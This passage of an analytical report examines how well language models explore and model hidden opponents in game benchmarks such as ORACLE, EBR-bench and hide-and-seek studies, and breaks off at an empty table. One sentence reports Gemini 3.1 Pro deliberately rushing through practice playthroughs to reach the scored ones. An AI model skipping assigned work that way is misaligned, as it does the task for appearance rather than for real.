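A side experiment gives a rough idea of how far scores can move for reasons other than exploration. For three models that had two exploration games, changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, moved scores in the game task by between 4.6 and 13.5 percentage points, sometimes up and sometimes down. The leading model's four-point gain on easy opponents is smaller than any of these changes, while its 17-point gain on hard opponents is larger than all of them but comes from only 16 games.

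Yin and colleagues contrast the game task with code, circuits and puzzles, where the larger setting raised average performance by over 10 per cent. They conclude that models are bad at developing efficient exploration strategies in some tasks. But the larger setting changes more in the other tasks, where it doubles the exploration and gives the model a second attempt at every test item. In the game task, it adds only an exploration game.

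A model also has less to gain from a second game than from ten more queries to a circuit. Four of the twelve opponents repeat a fixed cycle, and one exploration game already shows every action they will play in the recorded game. A model that scores badly against them after one game has failed to use that information, and showing it the same sequence again may not help.

The clearest failure of this kind involves an opponent that plays rock and scissors with equal probability. Almost all the models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to beat it after two exploration games. The best response is to always play rock, which ties with rock and beats scissors. This never loses a round, and it has only a 1 in 256 chance of finishing an eight-round game without a win. The models had also seen at least 16 of the opponent's actions, and a player who chose evenly among all three would go that long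 without playing paper less than 0.2 per cent of the time. Bad luck can hardly explain the result. The models either didn't notice that the opponent never played paper or didn't work out how to respond.

### How people did

Yin and colleagues also tested people, who did better than the leading model in every comparison on the game task:

| Opponents | People, one exploration game | People, two | Leading model, one | Leading model, two |
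|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easy | 88% | 98% | 79% | 83% |
| Four hard | 65% | 100% | 35% | 52% |

The second exploration game raised people's scores by 10 and 35 points and the model's by 4 and 17 points. Against the hard opponents, it brought people to the maximum score but closed only about a quarter of the model's gap to that maximum.

These numbers should be read with caution. The participants were undergraduate and graduate students of mathematics, physics and computer science at several top universities, but Yin and colleagues don't say how many there were. To save money, they tested people on only a random subset of the hard opponents. A nine-point lead on easy opponents after one game could easily be noise.

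The last column for the hard opponents is harder to dismiss. People reached the maximum against these four opponents after two exploration games, so two games must have contained enough information to play well. The model also had two games but reached 52 per cent. The number of exploration games therefore did not limit its score, though it may have chosen less informative moves in them.

### More thinking helped more than more practice

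Extended thinking lets a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Yin and colleagues compared versions of three models with and without it, and varied how much thinking some models could do. Each model had two exploration games. The table gives the change in score on the game task, in percentage points.

| Model | What changed | Easy opponents | Hard opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
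| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off to on | +7.9 | +14.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking off to on | +18.7 | +16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking off to on | +21.3 | +7.4 |
| o4-mini | Low to medium effort | +14.3 | +10.8 |
| o3-mini | Low to medium effort | +11.1 | +12.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Limit of 2,000 to 20,000 tokens | −9.6 | +4.6 |

Turning thinking on raised the score in all six cases, by 14 points on average. None of these increases is much larger than the differences caused by changing the temperature, but chance is unlikely to explain why all six scores rose. Raising the thinking limit for Claude 4 Sonnet had no clear benefit, so the gains may level off once a model can think at moderate length.

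Thinking gives a model no extra games, so the gains suggest that models without it left evidence unused. This fits their failure against the rock-and-scissors opponent. Thinking might have helped models choose better experiments during practice, find the pattern in past games, or work out the best response. Yin and colleagues kept thinking on or off for the whole session, so their results can't separate these possibilities. Turning it on only for the scored game would show how much of the gain comes from better exploration.

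### Withholding the replies until the end

Yin and colleagues tested whether models adapt their exploration, using circuits and ciphers but not games. The model had to choose its queries without seeing any replies, and received the full list of queries and answers only in the last exploration turn. A model that uses each reply to choose its next query should do worse under this restriction.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini scored about the same either way. Yin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models can't adapt their exploration to what they find. They sort explorers into three tiers: those who explore at random, those who follow a reasonable plan without revising it, and those who revise their plan after each reply. In their view, most models were in the first tier and the best reasoning models sometimes reached the second, while only people reached the third.

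Equal scores would also result if planning the queries in advance worked well enough, and the theoretical part of the same paper suggests that it often does. For circuits, Yin and colleagues recommend setting all inputs to zero and then switching on each input by itself, with a few extra queries for more complicated circuits. For a simple substitution cipher, one query containing every letter reveals the whole rule. Neither plan depends on the replies, so a perfect explorer might also score about the same with and without immediate feedback.

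Yin and colleagues give an example of poor exploration that is very close to this recommended plan. With immediate feedback on an eight-input circuit, o4-mini used its ten queries to test all zeros, each input by itself, and one pair of inputs. They call this exhaustive and inefficient, but they also estimate that this circuit takes between six and nine queries to identify. o4-mini then got every test item wrong, and it seems to have failed mainly at working out the circuit from good data.

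In their other, more convincing example, Gemini 2.5 Pro used four of its ten queries to a zigzag cipher on the single letters a, b, c and z. A zigzag cipher usually rearranges the letters of a message, so a one-letter message reveals nothing about the rearrangement. A model using the replies to choose its queries would have tried a longer message after the first of these.

Telling models to explore better had no consistent effect. Yin and colleagues, again using circuits and ciphers, instructed models to keep an efficient exploration strategy by reflecting on earlier feedback. With this instruction, o3's score rose from 26 to 33 per cent on easy ciphers but fell from 15 to 3 per cent on hard ones.

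Giving models many more queries helped in some tasks. On easy circuits, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30 per cent with five queries and one attempt at each test item, and 88 per cent with 30 queries and two attempts. This experiment did not include the game task, so ORACLE has no results for games with more than two exploration games.

It would be easy to adapt the withheld-feedback experiment to games by hiding the opponent's actions during the exploration game and showing the agent the complete record at the end. The experiment would be informative only for opponents whose early actions change which move is worth trying next. If an opponent has a set reply to each of seven actions, an agent can play every action once and learn the replies from the record, so it loses nothing by not seeing them during the game.

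### The missing comparison with no practice

ORACLE's game task has no zero-exploration control, so readers can't tell from the published scores how much the first exploration game helps. That game is probably the most useful one, because the model learns how the interface works and sees the opponent for the first time.

Exploration could help less than the scores suggest, because a model also learns during the recorded game. Suppose a player with no exploration games needs three rounds to spot the opponent's rule, earns nothing in those rounds and wins every round after that. It would earn 5 of 8 possible points (63 per cent) in the shortest game and 12 of 15 (80 per cent) in the longest. The leading model scored 79 per cent against easy opponents after one exploration game, and a quick learner could come close to that without any exploration.

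The control would require only 48 recorded games for each model (twelve opponents at four game lengths), half as many games as the setting with one exploration game. Running it on each opponent separately would be especially useful, since practice should matter most when the opponent's rule takes many rounds to find. For instance, an agent that sees a seven-action cycle once in an eight-round game has only one round left to exploit it, whereas it can recognise "copy the last move" almost at once.

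### Learning over 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Models did much better in an experiment that gave them far more evidence. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in 300-round games against 15 programmed opponents. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model played each opponent 20 times in November and December 2025. A model gained three points for a win, got none for a tie, and lost one point for a loss.

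There were no exploration games and every round counted, so learning shows up as a win rate that rises during the game. Before each round, the model received the rules, a list of all previous rounds, and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. Each round was a separate request, so the model kept none of its earlier reasoning and had to infer the strategy again from the list.

Seven of the opponents followed a simple rule 90 per cent of the time. Some cycled through the three actions, some responded to the player's last action, and the more complicated ones chose according to whether they had just won, lost or tied. Against these seven, both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner. People had similar win rates by late in the game.

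The human results came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played the same opponents. Wang and colleagues matched the conditions as closely as they could, but the models could see the complete record every time. After each round, people saw only the two actions, the result and a running tally of their progress, so they had to remember any longer pattern. This difference may explain part of the models' faster learning, and an experiment that gave people the complete record would show how much.

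All the models and people won at close to the rate of random play against the hardest of the seven opponents. This opponent's next action depended on the result of the last round and on how it had last changed its own action, which makes nine possible situations. Each situation would come up about 33 times on average over 300 rounds, and the opponent followed its rule 90% of the time. A player who sorted the record by situation would have found the rule easily, which suggests that the players had enough evidence but never considered this kind of rule.

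Extra evidence can even hurt performance. GPT OSS 120B's win rate fell as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't make sense of the lengthening record. Exploration games also add to the text a model has to read before it acts, so a weak model might do worse after practice than without it.

The other eight opponents adapted to the player. They counted patterns in the player's actions, predicted the next action and played whatever would beat it. A player could exploit them by tracking the same patterns, working out the opponent's next move and playing what beat it, but no person or model did this well. Against the two hardest opponents, the Gemini models and GPT-5.1 did only slightly better than random play, while people and GPT OSS 120B did worse than random because the opponents were exploiting them.

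This experiment can be compared with ORACLE because Yin and colleagues also tested the two Gemini models. In ORACLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't beat a simple random opponent after two short exploration games, but it quickly learned to exploit simple rules in this experiment's longer games. The longer games gave the model up to 299 earlier rounds to learn from and a tidy record before every move. They also used standard rules, whereas ORACLE's rock-and-scissors opponent plays with the winning rules reversed. The result at least shows that a model's poor score in ORACLE's game task doesn't establish that the model is generally unable to learn from an opponent's actions.

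Progress before that had been quick. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Fan, Chen and others used a similar game of ten rounds, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play. GPT-4 could do some basic opponent modelling but was still worse than people. The games differed in length, which accounts for some of the difference in results, so the two experiments give only a rough measure of progress.

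### Practice in a long board game

In mid-2026, the best models still gained nothing from practice in a more complicated game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which is based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The test has the same two phases as ORACLE, but no opponent with a hidden strategy. A model plays 10 or 30 times and is told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs count, so it can use the rest to explore.

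Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models explored little during practice, even though it didn't count towards their scores. Players build a deck of cards before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. Epoch AI sorted decks into 32 broad types and found that each model used its most-used type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and in some cases in all of them. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the scored ones.

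Besides exploring poorly, the models struggled to use advice. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, but still far fewer than the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Within three months, practice had begun to help. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a regularly updated benchmark page, describes a control that ORACLE lacks. Some models play only twice and are told to score as high as possible immediately. Others play ten times, with the first eight playthroughs for learning. Each score is the better of the last two playthroughs, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of the extra practice.

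At the end of July 2026, the gain from extra practice was zero or negative for the models that Epoch AI had tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from it in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained between two and three. Going from 10 to 18 playthroughs added little, and Epoch AI stopped doing it because of the cost.

The smaller gains are not much bigger than the score changes that technical settings can cause. Because runs are so long, software must repeatedly replace the older part of the model's transcript with a summary, which Epoch AI calls compaction. In August, Epoch AI found that changing when compaction happens could move some models' scores by one to three objectives. The control may also include some practice, since a model can learn from its first playthrough before starting its second. This would make the measured gain smaller than the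 full benefit of practice.

Models depend on notes to keep specific information after each compaction, so a model that takes bad notes can explore well and still forget what it found. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI has since seen more capable models take better notes and gain more from practice. ORACLE's sessions are much shorter, and the whole record of one or two exploration games stays in the model's context, so forgetting is less likely to explain its results.

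Models' notes have also improved in other unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game environments that a model has to work out for itself. Like EBR-bench, it tests whether a model can learn how a world works, which may be easier than learning how another player thinks.

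A high score after practice can also have other causes. GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score in over half its attempts at Earthborne Rangers by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player had exploited it too. The scores alone don't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or as soon as it read the card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets players skip much of the strategy the benchmark is meant to test.

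Even with the ban, frontier models since Astra have scored above the median person on average. That median comes from the 13 people who completed the experiment, each paid for up to 60 hours of play. Epoch AI couldn't run the same control on people, so it compared people's last two playthroughs with their first two. People knew that the early playthroughs didn't count, which may have lowered their starting scores and made their improvement look larger.

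### Software and training that could improve exploration

Some of the weaknesses in these experiments might come from how researchers set up the models. In informal trials with mid-2026 models at EBR-bench's launch, Epoch AI let models run code and also tried the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, but saw no significant improvement. Single agents tended to repeat the same strategies, so in September Epoch AI added a version in which a main agent can send up to four others to play at the same time.

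*CATArena* (2025) tests learning between games through tournaments, in which agents play four board and card games and revise their strategies using feedback from earlier play. An agent's rivals can also improve, so it could make real progress without rising in the ranking. A fixed hidden opponent makes it easier to see whether the agent has improved.

Training may matter more than software for how well models explore. Yin and colleagues suggest that models explore badly because their training never requires exploration. A model first learns to predict text and then to answer questions, without being put in an unknown environment where it has to choose what to find out. They did not test this explanation because the strongest models in their experiments were closed to outside researchers.

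If the explanation is right, it matters which games earn a reward during training. In the earlier example of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of being an unconditional cooperator and otherwise plays grim trigger. Defecting at once in a scored game to find out which it is lowers the agent's average score from 31 points to 23.8, so training that rewards each game separately would teach the agent not to test its opponent.

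If training covers an exploration game followed by a recorded game and rewards only the second, defecting in the exploration game raises the average from 31 to 31.9 points, so training would favour it. But the signal is weak, because defecting helps only in the one series out of ten where the opponent turns out to be a cooperator, and the agent must also learn to use the result. Training may take a great many games to reliably link this early defection to a better score later.

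The shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained also learned across a series of games, but every game counted towards its score and its opponent was learning too. Training an agent to explore would instead use many fixed opponents, each with a different hidden strategy. Testing the agent on opponents it had not trained against would show whether it had learned how to explore or had only memorised the likely strategies.

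## What counts as modelling an opponent

An agent can win without knowing its opponent's strategy, so a high score doesn't show that the agent has learned it. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors opens with rock, then always plays the move that beats the agent's previous one. An agent that repeats the sequence paper, rock, scissors will win every round. It may have worked out the opponent's rule, or it may play that sequence by default.

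### Five achievements and their evidence

An agent scores well if its points come close to the best possible total against its opponent. An agent that repeats paper, rock, scissors out of habit would meet this standard against an opponent that repeats rock, scissors, paper, even if it hadn't noticed the opponent's pattern.

Adjusting to reward means choosing an action more often because it has earned points. An agent can do this by tracking only its own score. Evidence of this would be play that shifts towards actions that have earned points, and towards different actions in a version of the game that scores them differently.

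To count as predicting the next action, an agent's forecasts must beat a simple guess. *Beyond Successful Play*, the hide-and-seek study, compares forecasts with two such guesses, a constant 50 per cent and the share of earlier rounds in which the opponent chose each action. Testers could also look for prediction in the agent's play by reversing the winning rules after practice while the opponent carries on as before. An agent that expects the opponent to play paper next can work out its new best action immediately, while one that has only learned which of its own actions win will lose some rounds first.

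Predicting what the opponent would do after untried moves is harder. An agent that wins by repeating paper, rock, scissors never throws the same thing twice in a row, and it sees the opponent cycle through rock, scissors and paper. The agent could forecast every throw correctly while wrongly believing that the opponent ignores its moves. Testers therefore need its forecasts for histories it has not produced, such as throwing paper in both of the first two rounds. In round 3, a cycling opponent would throw paper, but the real one, which responds to the agent's throws, would throw scissors. Testers have the opponent's program, so they can check a forecast for any history.

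Attributing beliefs or aims means explaining the opponent's actions by what it thinks and wants, for instance "it expects me to repeat my last action, and it wants to win". This predicts the same throws as the list of replies, so records of ordinary games can't distinguish the two. To separate them, testers would have to change what the opponent knows or wants. If they reversed the winning rules and told the opponent, one that wanted to win would answer rock with scissors, while one that followed the list would still answer with paper. An agent that attributes beliefs should change its forecast as soon as it learns what the opponent has been told, before it sees any new behaviour.

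### From a high score to an inferred strategy

The argument for crediting a model with inference usually goes like this:

1. The agent scored near the maximum.
2. Only an agent that had inferred the strategy could have done so.
3. Therefore, the agent inferred the strategy.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The score establishes the first, so everything depends on the second.

Yin and colleagues defend something close to the second premise. They accept that language models can reach right answers through faulty reasoning, but they argue that a wrong line of reasoning will not succeed on every test sample. The argument is convincing for ciphers. Each cipher comes with eight test texts, and a model with the wrong rule would be very unlikely to encrypt all eight correctly. The model also doesn't choose the texts, so it can't avoid the parts of the cipher it has misunderstood.

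In a game, by contrast, an agent can play so that it faces only the part of the opponent's strategy that it knows, or that happens to suit it, and the recorded game will never test the rest. ORACLE uses four recorded games of different lengths, but this doesn't solve the problem if the agent plays the same way in all of them.

RPS7 Mapping, the "hard" ORACLE opponent, has a set reply to each of the agent's seven actions. The table lists these replies and what happens to an agent that repeats an action.

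| Agent's previous action | Opponent's reply | Result if the agent repeats its action |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Fire | Win |
| Paper | Water | Win |
| Fire | Sponge | Win |
| Water | Rock | Win |
| Sponge | Scissors | Loss |
| Scissors | Air | Missing from the printed rules |
| Air | Missing from the printed strategy | Unknown |

An agent that throws rock in every round will win every round after the first, and the same is true of paper, fire and water. It doesn't need to know that the opponent reacts to it. An agent that picked one of the seven actions at random and repeated it would have a 57 per cent chance of choosing one of these four, and would average roughly half the maximum score even if the other three actions earned nothing.

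An agent that only adjusts to reward can also do very well. Suppose it repeats any action that wins and switches after a loss. It opens with sponge and loses, then switches to fire, which beats the scissors that the opponent plays in reply to sponge. It then keeps playing fire and wins every remaining round. The same happens whenever this agent wins a round with one of the four actions, because it then repeats that action.

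Gemini 2.0 Flash got full marks against RPS7 Mapping after one exploration game. The leading model, o3, got 40 per cent against the same opponent. Gemini 2.0 Flash was otherwise one of the weakest players in the benchmark. It scored zero against four of the other five hard opponents and 15 per cent against the fifth, and its average against easy opponents was the second lowest of the 19 models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash could have got its result either by repeating one action or by inferring the opponent's strategy. The printed strategy doesn't give the opponent's first action, but if the opponent opens with rock, as two others in the seven-action game do, repeating either paper or water wins every round. The model's score fell to 62 per cent with a second exploration game, but the drop could easily be noise.

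This one opponent also distorts the averages. After one exploration game, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 19 per cent against the six hard opponents, but it would have averaged 3 per cent without RPS7 Mapping.

A high score can still be evidence of inference without being proof. The evidence is stronger the less often an agent that knows nothing about the strategy would score as high. Suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance before the game that an agent has inferred the strategy, and that an agent that has inferred it gets near the maximum 90 per cent of the time. A near-maximum score then raises the probability of inference to only 61 per cent if an uninformed agent would do as well 57 per cent of the time, but to 99 per cent if an uninformed agent would do as well 1 per cent of the time.

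Testers could estimate these rates by playing simple programs against every opponent, such as programs that repeat one action, cycle through several, or stay with whichever action won last. The second premise is reasonable for opponents that defeat all such programs, but RPS7 Mapping does not defeat them all.

### Knowing the strategy and still losing

The reverse inference, from a low score to a failure to understand the opponent, is also unsafe. In ORACLE's card game, one opponent opens with its middle card. If the agent's first card is higher, the opponent then plays its higher cards in ascending order, followed by its lower cards in descending order. Suppose two agents both know this rule and play a game with nine cards:

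| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| First agent | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Second agent | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first agent plays its lowest card against the nine, which it can't beat, and beats every other card by one. It scores seven points, the maximum. The second agent always plays its highest remaining card and scores zero. Both could have forecast all nine of the opponent's cards, but the second planned badly.

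An agent can also misapply the game's rules. ORACLE's rock-and-scissors opponent plays under reversed rules, in which scissors beat rock. A model might notice that this opponent never throws paper and then throw rock every time, which would be the best response under the ordinary rules. Under the reversed rules, the best response is scissors, and rock ties half the rounds and loses the rest. Yin and colleagues count negative totals as zero, so this model would get the same score as one that had noticed nothing.

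Poor arithmetic can have the same effect. In one of ORACLE's physics tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simple harmonic motion, the regular swing of an object on a spring, but miscalculated the object's position. Formatting also matters, because a model that keeps breaking the required output format loses the turn. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash were especially bad at following it.

Asking an agent to forecast what its opponent will do before each move would show whether it had predicted correctly but then chosen badly. Some experiments now score these forecasts separately from points.

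### Established kinds of opponent model

Researchers built programs that model their opponents long before language models existed. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys this work and defines a model as a function that takes some part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal or its general type of play. The survey groups the main methods into seven kinds.

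| Kind of model | What it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | The odds of each action, learned from past actions | After my rock, it has thrown paper four times out of four |
| Type-based reasoning | The odds of each action, from a list of known strategies | It is probably one of the players that cycle |
| Classification | A label or a number | It is an aggressive player |
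| Plan recognition | A goal and the steps towards it | It is saving bullets for a big attack |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating the opponent's own reasoning | It expects me to repeat rock, so it will throw paper |
| Graphical models | The odds of each action, from a diagram of what affects the opponent's choice | Its throw depends on my last throw but not on the score |
| Group modelling | The joint behaviour of several agents | Two defenders will move together |

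Policy reconstruction and type-based reasoning are the most relevant to short games against a hidden opponent. The simplest form of policy reconstruction counts how often the opponent has chosen each action. A better version keeps separate counts for different situations, but the number of situations grows quickly. Rock-paper-scissors has 81 if the last two rounds matter, and 30 rounds of practice would leave most of them unseen. Counts also give no prediction for a situation the agent has never seen. Albrecht and Stone describe methods that fill such gaps using the most similar situations on record, which requires a measure of similarity.

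Guessing an opponent's unseen replies is risky when its rule is irregular. Suppose an agent has seen how RPS7 Mapping replies to rock, paper, fire and water. Each reply loses to the action it answers, so the agent might reasonably conclude that this opponent always plays something that loses to the agent's previous action. The agent would then expect to win by repeating sponge, but it would lose because the opponent answers sponge with scissors.

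Type-based reasoning needs less evidence. The agent starts with a list of possible strategies and a probability for each. After every round, it raises the probability of the strategies that predicted what happened. If the opponent's strategy is on the list, a few rounds may be enough to find it.

The method can also make an agent confident in the wrong answer. Suppose an agent has beaten the earlier opponent, which answers rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock, for five rounds. The agent considers only two explanations, equally likely at first: a fixed cycle of rock, scissors, paper, or random play with equal odds. The five throws were certain under the cycle but had a probability of (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, under random play. The agent is now 99.6 per cent sure of the cycle, which is wrong. If it had included the true strategy as a third, equally likely explanation, it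 would now give the cycle and the true strategy just under 50 per cent each.

Albrecht and Stone stress that such probabilities only compare the strategies on the list and can't show that any of them is correct. The agent could instead test each strategy by itself and reject it if the opponent's actions don't fit. In this example, that would not help until the agent made an unusual move, because the cycle fits the record perfectly.

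### Models that nobody states in words

This definition doesn't require a model of an opponent to be in words. A table of counts is a model, and so is a neural network that turns a history into a prediction. A language model might likewise hold a prediction in its internal state and output only "rock". ORACLE's game task allows language models to output only actions, so the lack of a stated strategy is not evidence that a language model failed to infer it.

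Some agents benefit from information about the opponent without predicting its actions, which Albrecht and Stone call implicit modelling. For example, an agent might have several ready-made strategies, each the best response to a different opponent, and follow whichever has worked best so far. Its choice gives some information about which opponent it is facing, but the agent makes no prediction that anyone could check. It adjusts to reward, and does so well because its designers modelled the opponents in advance. Explicit models are easier to inspect, and an agent can use the same one with different planning methods.

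If an agent correctly stated its opponent's strategy, that would be good evidence that it had inferred the strategy, but it wouldn't show that the agent used it when choosing an action. *Beyond Successful Play* includes a condition in which models have to describe the opponent's strategy, predict its next action and name the best reply before they act. It cautions that a stated prediction may not have caused the choice that follows.

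Yin and colleagues suggest asking models to write the hidden rule as a program, which they consider a good way to distinguish understanding from pattern matching. They already do this for three of the physics systems. Testers could run such a program on any history, including ones the model never saw, and could simulate millions of games against a random opponent. But a model might understand a rule and still fail to write working code.

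Every way of expressing a model of an opponent requires some additional skill, such as planning, explaining or programming. Predicting what the opponent would do, given game histories chosen by the testers, seems to require the least, and it tests the agent's knowledge of the opponent directly. An agent that predicts correctly has a model of its opponent, even if it can't describe the opponent's rule.

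### Does a fixed rule have beliefs?

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Researchers disagree about whether success against a simple game opponent counts as theory of mind.

Wang and Liu (2025) use a broad sense of opponent modelling in *Observer, Not Player*. They object to win rates because a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck in one number. In their test, a language model watches two players of rock-paper-scissors and tries to identify their strategies and forecast how often each player will win, lose or draw. Of the 19 strategies, three always play the same action, 13 choose at random with fixed odds, and three react to the other player. Wang and Liu describe the test as a proxy for "mind-like inference".

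Wang and Liu's design separates prediction from play, but a player that always throws rock has no beliefs to infer. A correct forecast of the results may not even identify the strategy. Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal odds, all 19 strategies win, lose and draw equally often. Against constant rock, a strategy that always beats the other player's last action eventually gets the same results as constant paper. It therefore matters that Wang and Liu also report how often the model names the right strategies.

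*Beyond Successful Play* sets a stricter standard. It counts only inferring mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, as modelling an opponent, and warns that an agent may adapt successfully without doing this, by learning patterns of behaviour. Some opponents in the study are therefore programs with explicit beliefs. In every round, the program stores a probability that the agent will choose a given action and uses it to decide what to do. Testers can compare this probability with a language model's estimate of the opponent's belief. More advanced versions of these opponents also model how the agent learns. Other opponents serve as controls and follow simple rules, such as repeating an action after a win and switching after a loss.

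A third view emphasizes adaptation. Wang and Liu cite a 2025 position paper by Riemer and others that distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to new partners. A model that forecasts well but plays badly falls short of the functional standard. A model that plays well but has only learned patterns could meet that standard and still fail the one in *Beyond Successful Play*, in which case the two sides would disagree only about what to call its ability.

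There is a strong case for describing opponents purely by their behaviour in a benchmark such as ORACLE. A list of replies predicts everything that RPS7 Mapping does, so attributing goals to it adds nothing and could mislead an agent. An agent that assumed RPS7 Mapping wanted to win might abandon a winning plan because it expected RPS7 Mapping to eventually stop giving a reply that kept losing.

There is also a general argument for the behavioural view. An opponent's beliefs in these games depend on the history of play, and its actions depend on its beliefs. A long enough list of histories and the actions that followed them would therefore predict the opponent as well as a model of its beliefs would.

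But such a list could be enormous, and it would apply only to one version of the game. In hide-and-seek, the seeker wants to match the other player's action, and the hider wants to avoid matching it. Suppose an opponent playing as seeker believes that the agent will probably choose the first action, and so chooses it too. If the opponent became the hider with the same belief, it would choose the second action. An agent that had inferred the belief could predict this switch, whereas one that had learned only the seeker's pattern would have to learn the hider's pattern from scratch.

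The dispute is therefore partly about which opponents are being discussed. Even a fixed strategy can involve something like a belief. Under fictitious play, for example, the opponent predicts the agent's next move from counts of its past moves, and would respond differently to the same counts if the payoffs changed. RPS7 Mapping, by contrast, replies without estimating the agent's next move, and its replies would stay the same if the winning rules were reversed.

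Mentalistic models have practical limits, even against opponents with beliefs. Reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think" could continue forever, so programs that use it stop at a fixed depth. Albrecht and Stone report that, according to a model fitted to a large set of human games, people reasoned to an average depth of 1.5 steps. In experiments with artificial agents in games including repeated rock-paper-scissors, reasoning deeper than two steps gave no significant benefit.

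## Inferring a strategy compared with using one that is supplied

To win by modelling its opponent, an agent must forecast the opponent's next action from the history of play, work out the best response, and play it. When an agent scores poorly, researchers can narrow down which step went wrong by doing one of them for it. If the agent plays well once it is given a correct forecast, its problem was forecasting; otherwise, it is failing to work out the best response or to play it.

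Researchers can also calculate what an agent would have earned by acting on its own forecasts. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) did this for open models from 2023 that played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same throw. Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8 per cent of the opponent's throws correctly, but it scored 0.97 points a round less than the best response, and random throws would have scored one point less. Acting on its forecasts would have left it only 0.05 points short. Mixtral 8x7B came closest to the best response among the language models, at 0.54 points a round short, while a simple learning program was 0.08 short.

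Those models could forecast but didn't use their forecasts. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the strongest models tested, by contrast, usually respond sensibly to their forecasts, at least in games with two actions, but have trouble making forecasts from the history alone.

The table lists the kinds of help that testers can give, from least to most.

| What the model receives | What it still has to work out |
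|---|---|
| The history of play | How the opponent chooses, its next action and the best response |
| The history and a description of the opponent's type | What the opponent currently expects, its next action and the best response |
| The opponent's current belief about the model's next move | The opponent's next action and the best response |
| The odds of the opponent's next action | The best response |

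### Hide-and-seek against opponents with recorded beliefs

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) uses most of these kinds of help. In its two-action game of hide-and-seek, the seeker gains a point for each match and loses one for each mismatch, and the hider's scores are the reverse. In each main condition, a model plays 20 games of 50 rounds, or 1,000 decisions. Choosing at random earns zero on average in either role, whatever the opponent does, so a clearly negative average means the opponent is exploiting the model.

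The most important opponents are three programs that learn during the game. Suppose one of them is the seeker and the model is hiding on the left or the right. The level-0 program estimates how often the model chooses each side. If the model has mostly hidden on the left, the program looks left.

The level-1 program assumes the model is a level-0 learner that tracks the program's habits. If the program has mostly looked left, it predicts that the model will hide on the right, so it looks right. The level-2 program allows for the model being at level 0 or level 1, and estimates from the history which is more likely. A level-1 hider would predict that a level-0 seeker will look on the hider's usual side, so it would hide on the other side. A level-2 seeker also looks on that other side if it infers that the hider is at level 1.

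The level-0 program tracks two numbers, the level-1 program 13 and the level-2 program 37. At every level, testers can see both the probability the program gives to the model's next action, called its belief, and the probability of the program's own next action.

Bigger models did not reliably play better against the level-2 program. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, averaged −4.9 points a game as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort didn't reliably help either. As hider, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B made the winning choice in 48.4 per cent of rounds at low effort, 47.0 per cent at medium and 47.7 per cent at high.

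Some models did far better against a simpler opponent that repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. Gemma 4 with thinking averaged +43.9 points as hider against this opponent and −1.8 against the level-2 program. But a high score against the simpler opponent is weak evidence that an agent has modelled it. If that opponent never breaks its rule, an agent that alternates between the two actions can lose only the first round and scores at least 48 of 50 points. In one condition, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 in all 20 games.

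### Predicting before moving

The table shows how the average score per game changed when models had to give a strategy, a prediction and a best reply before moving, compared with giving only an action. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|---|
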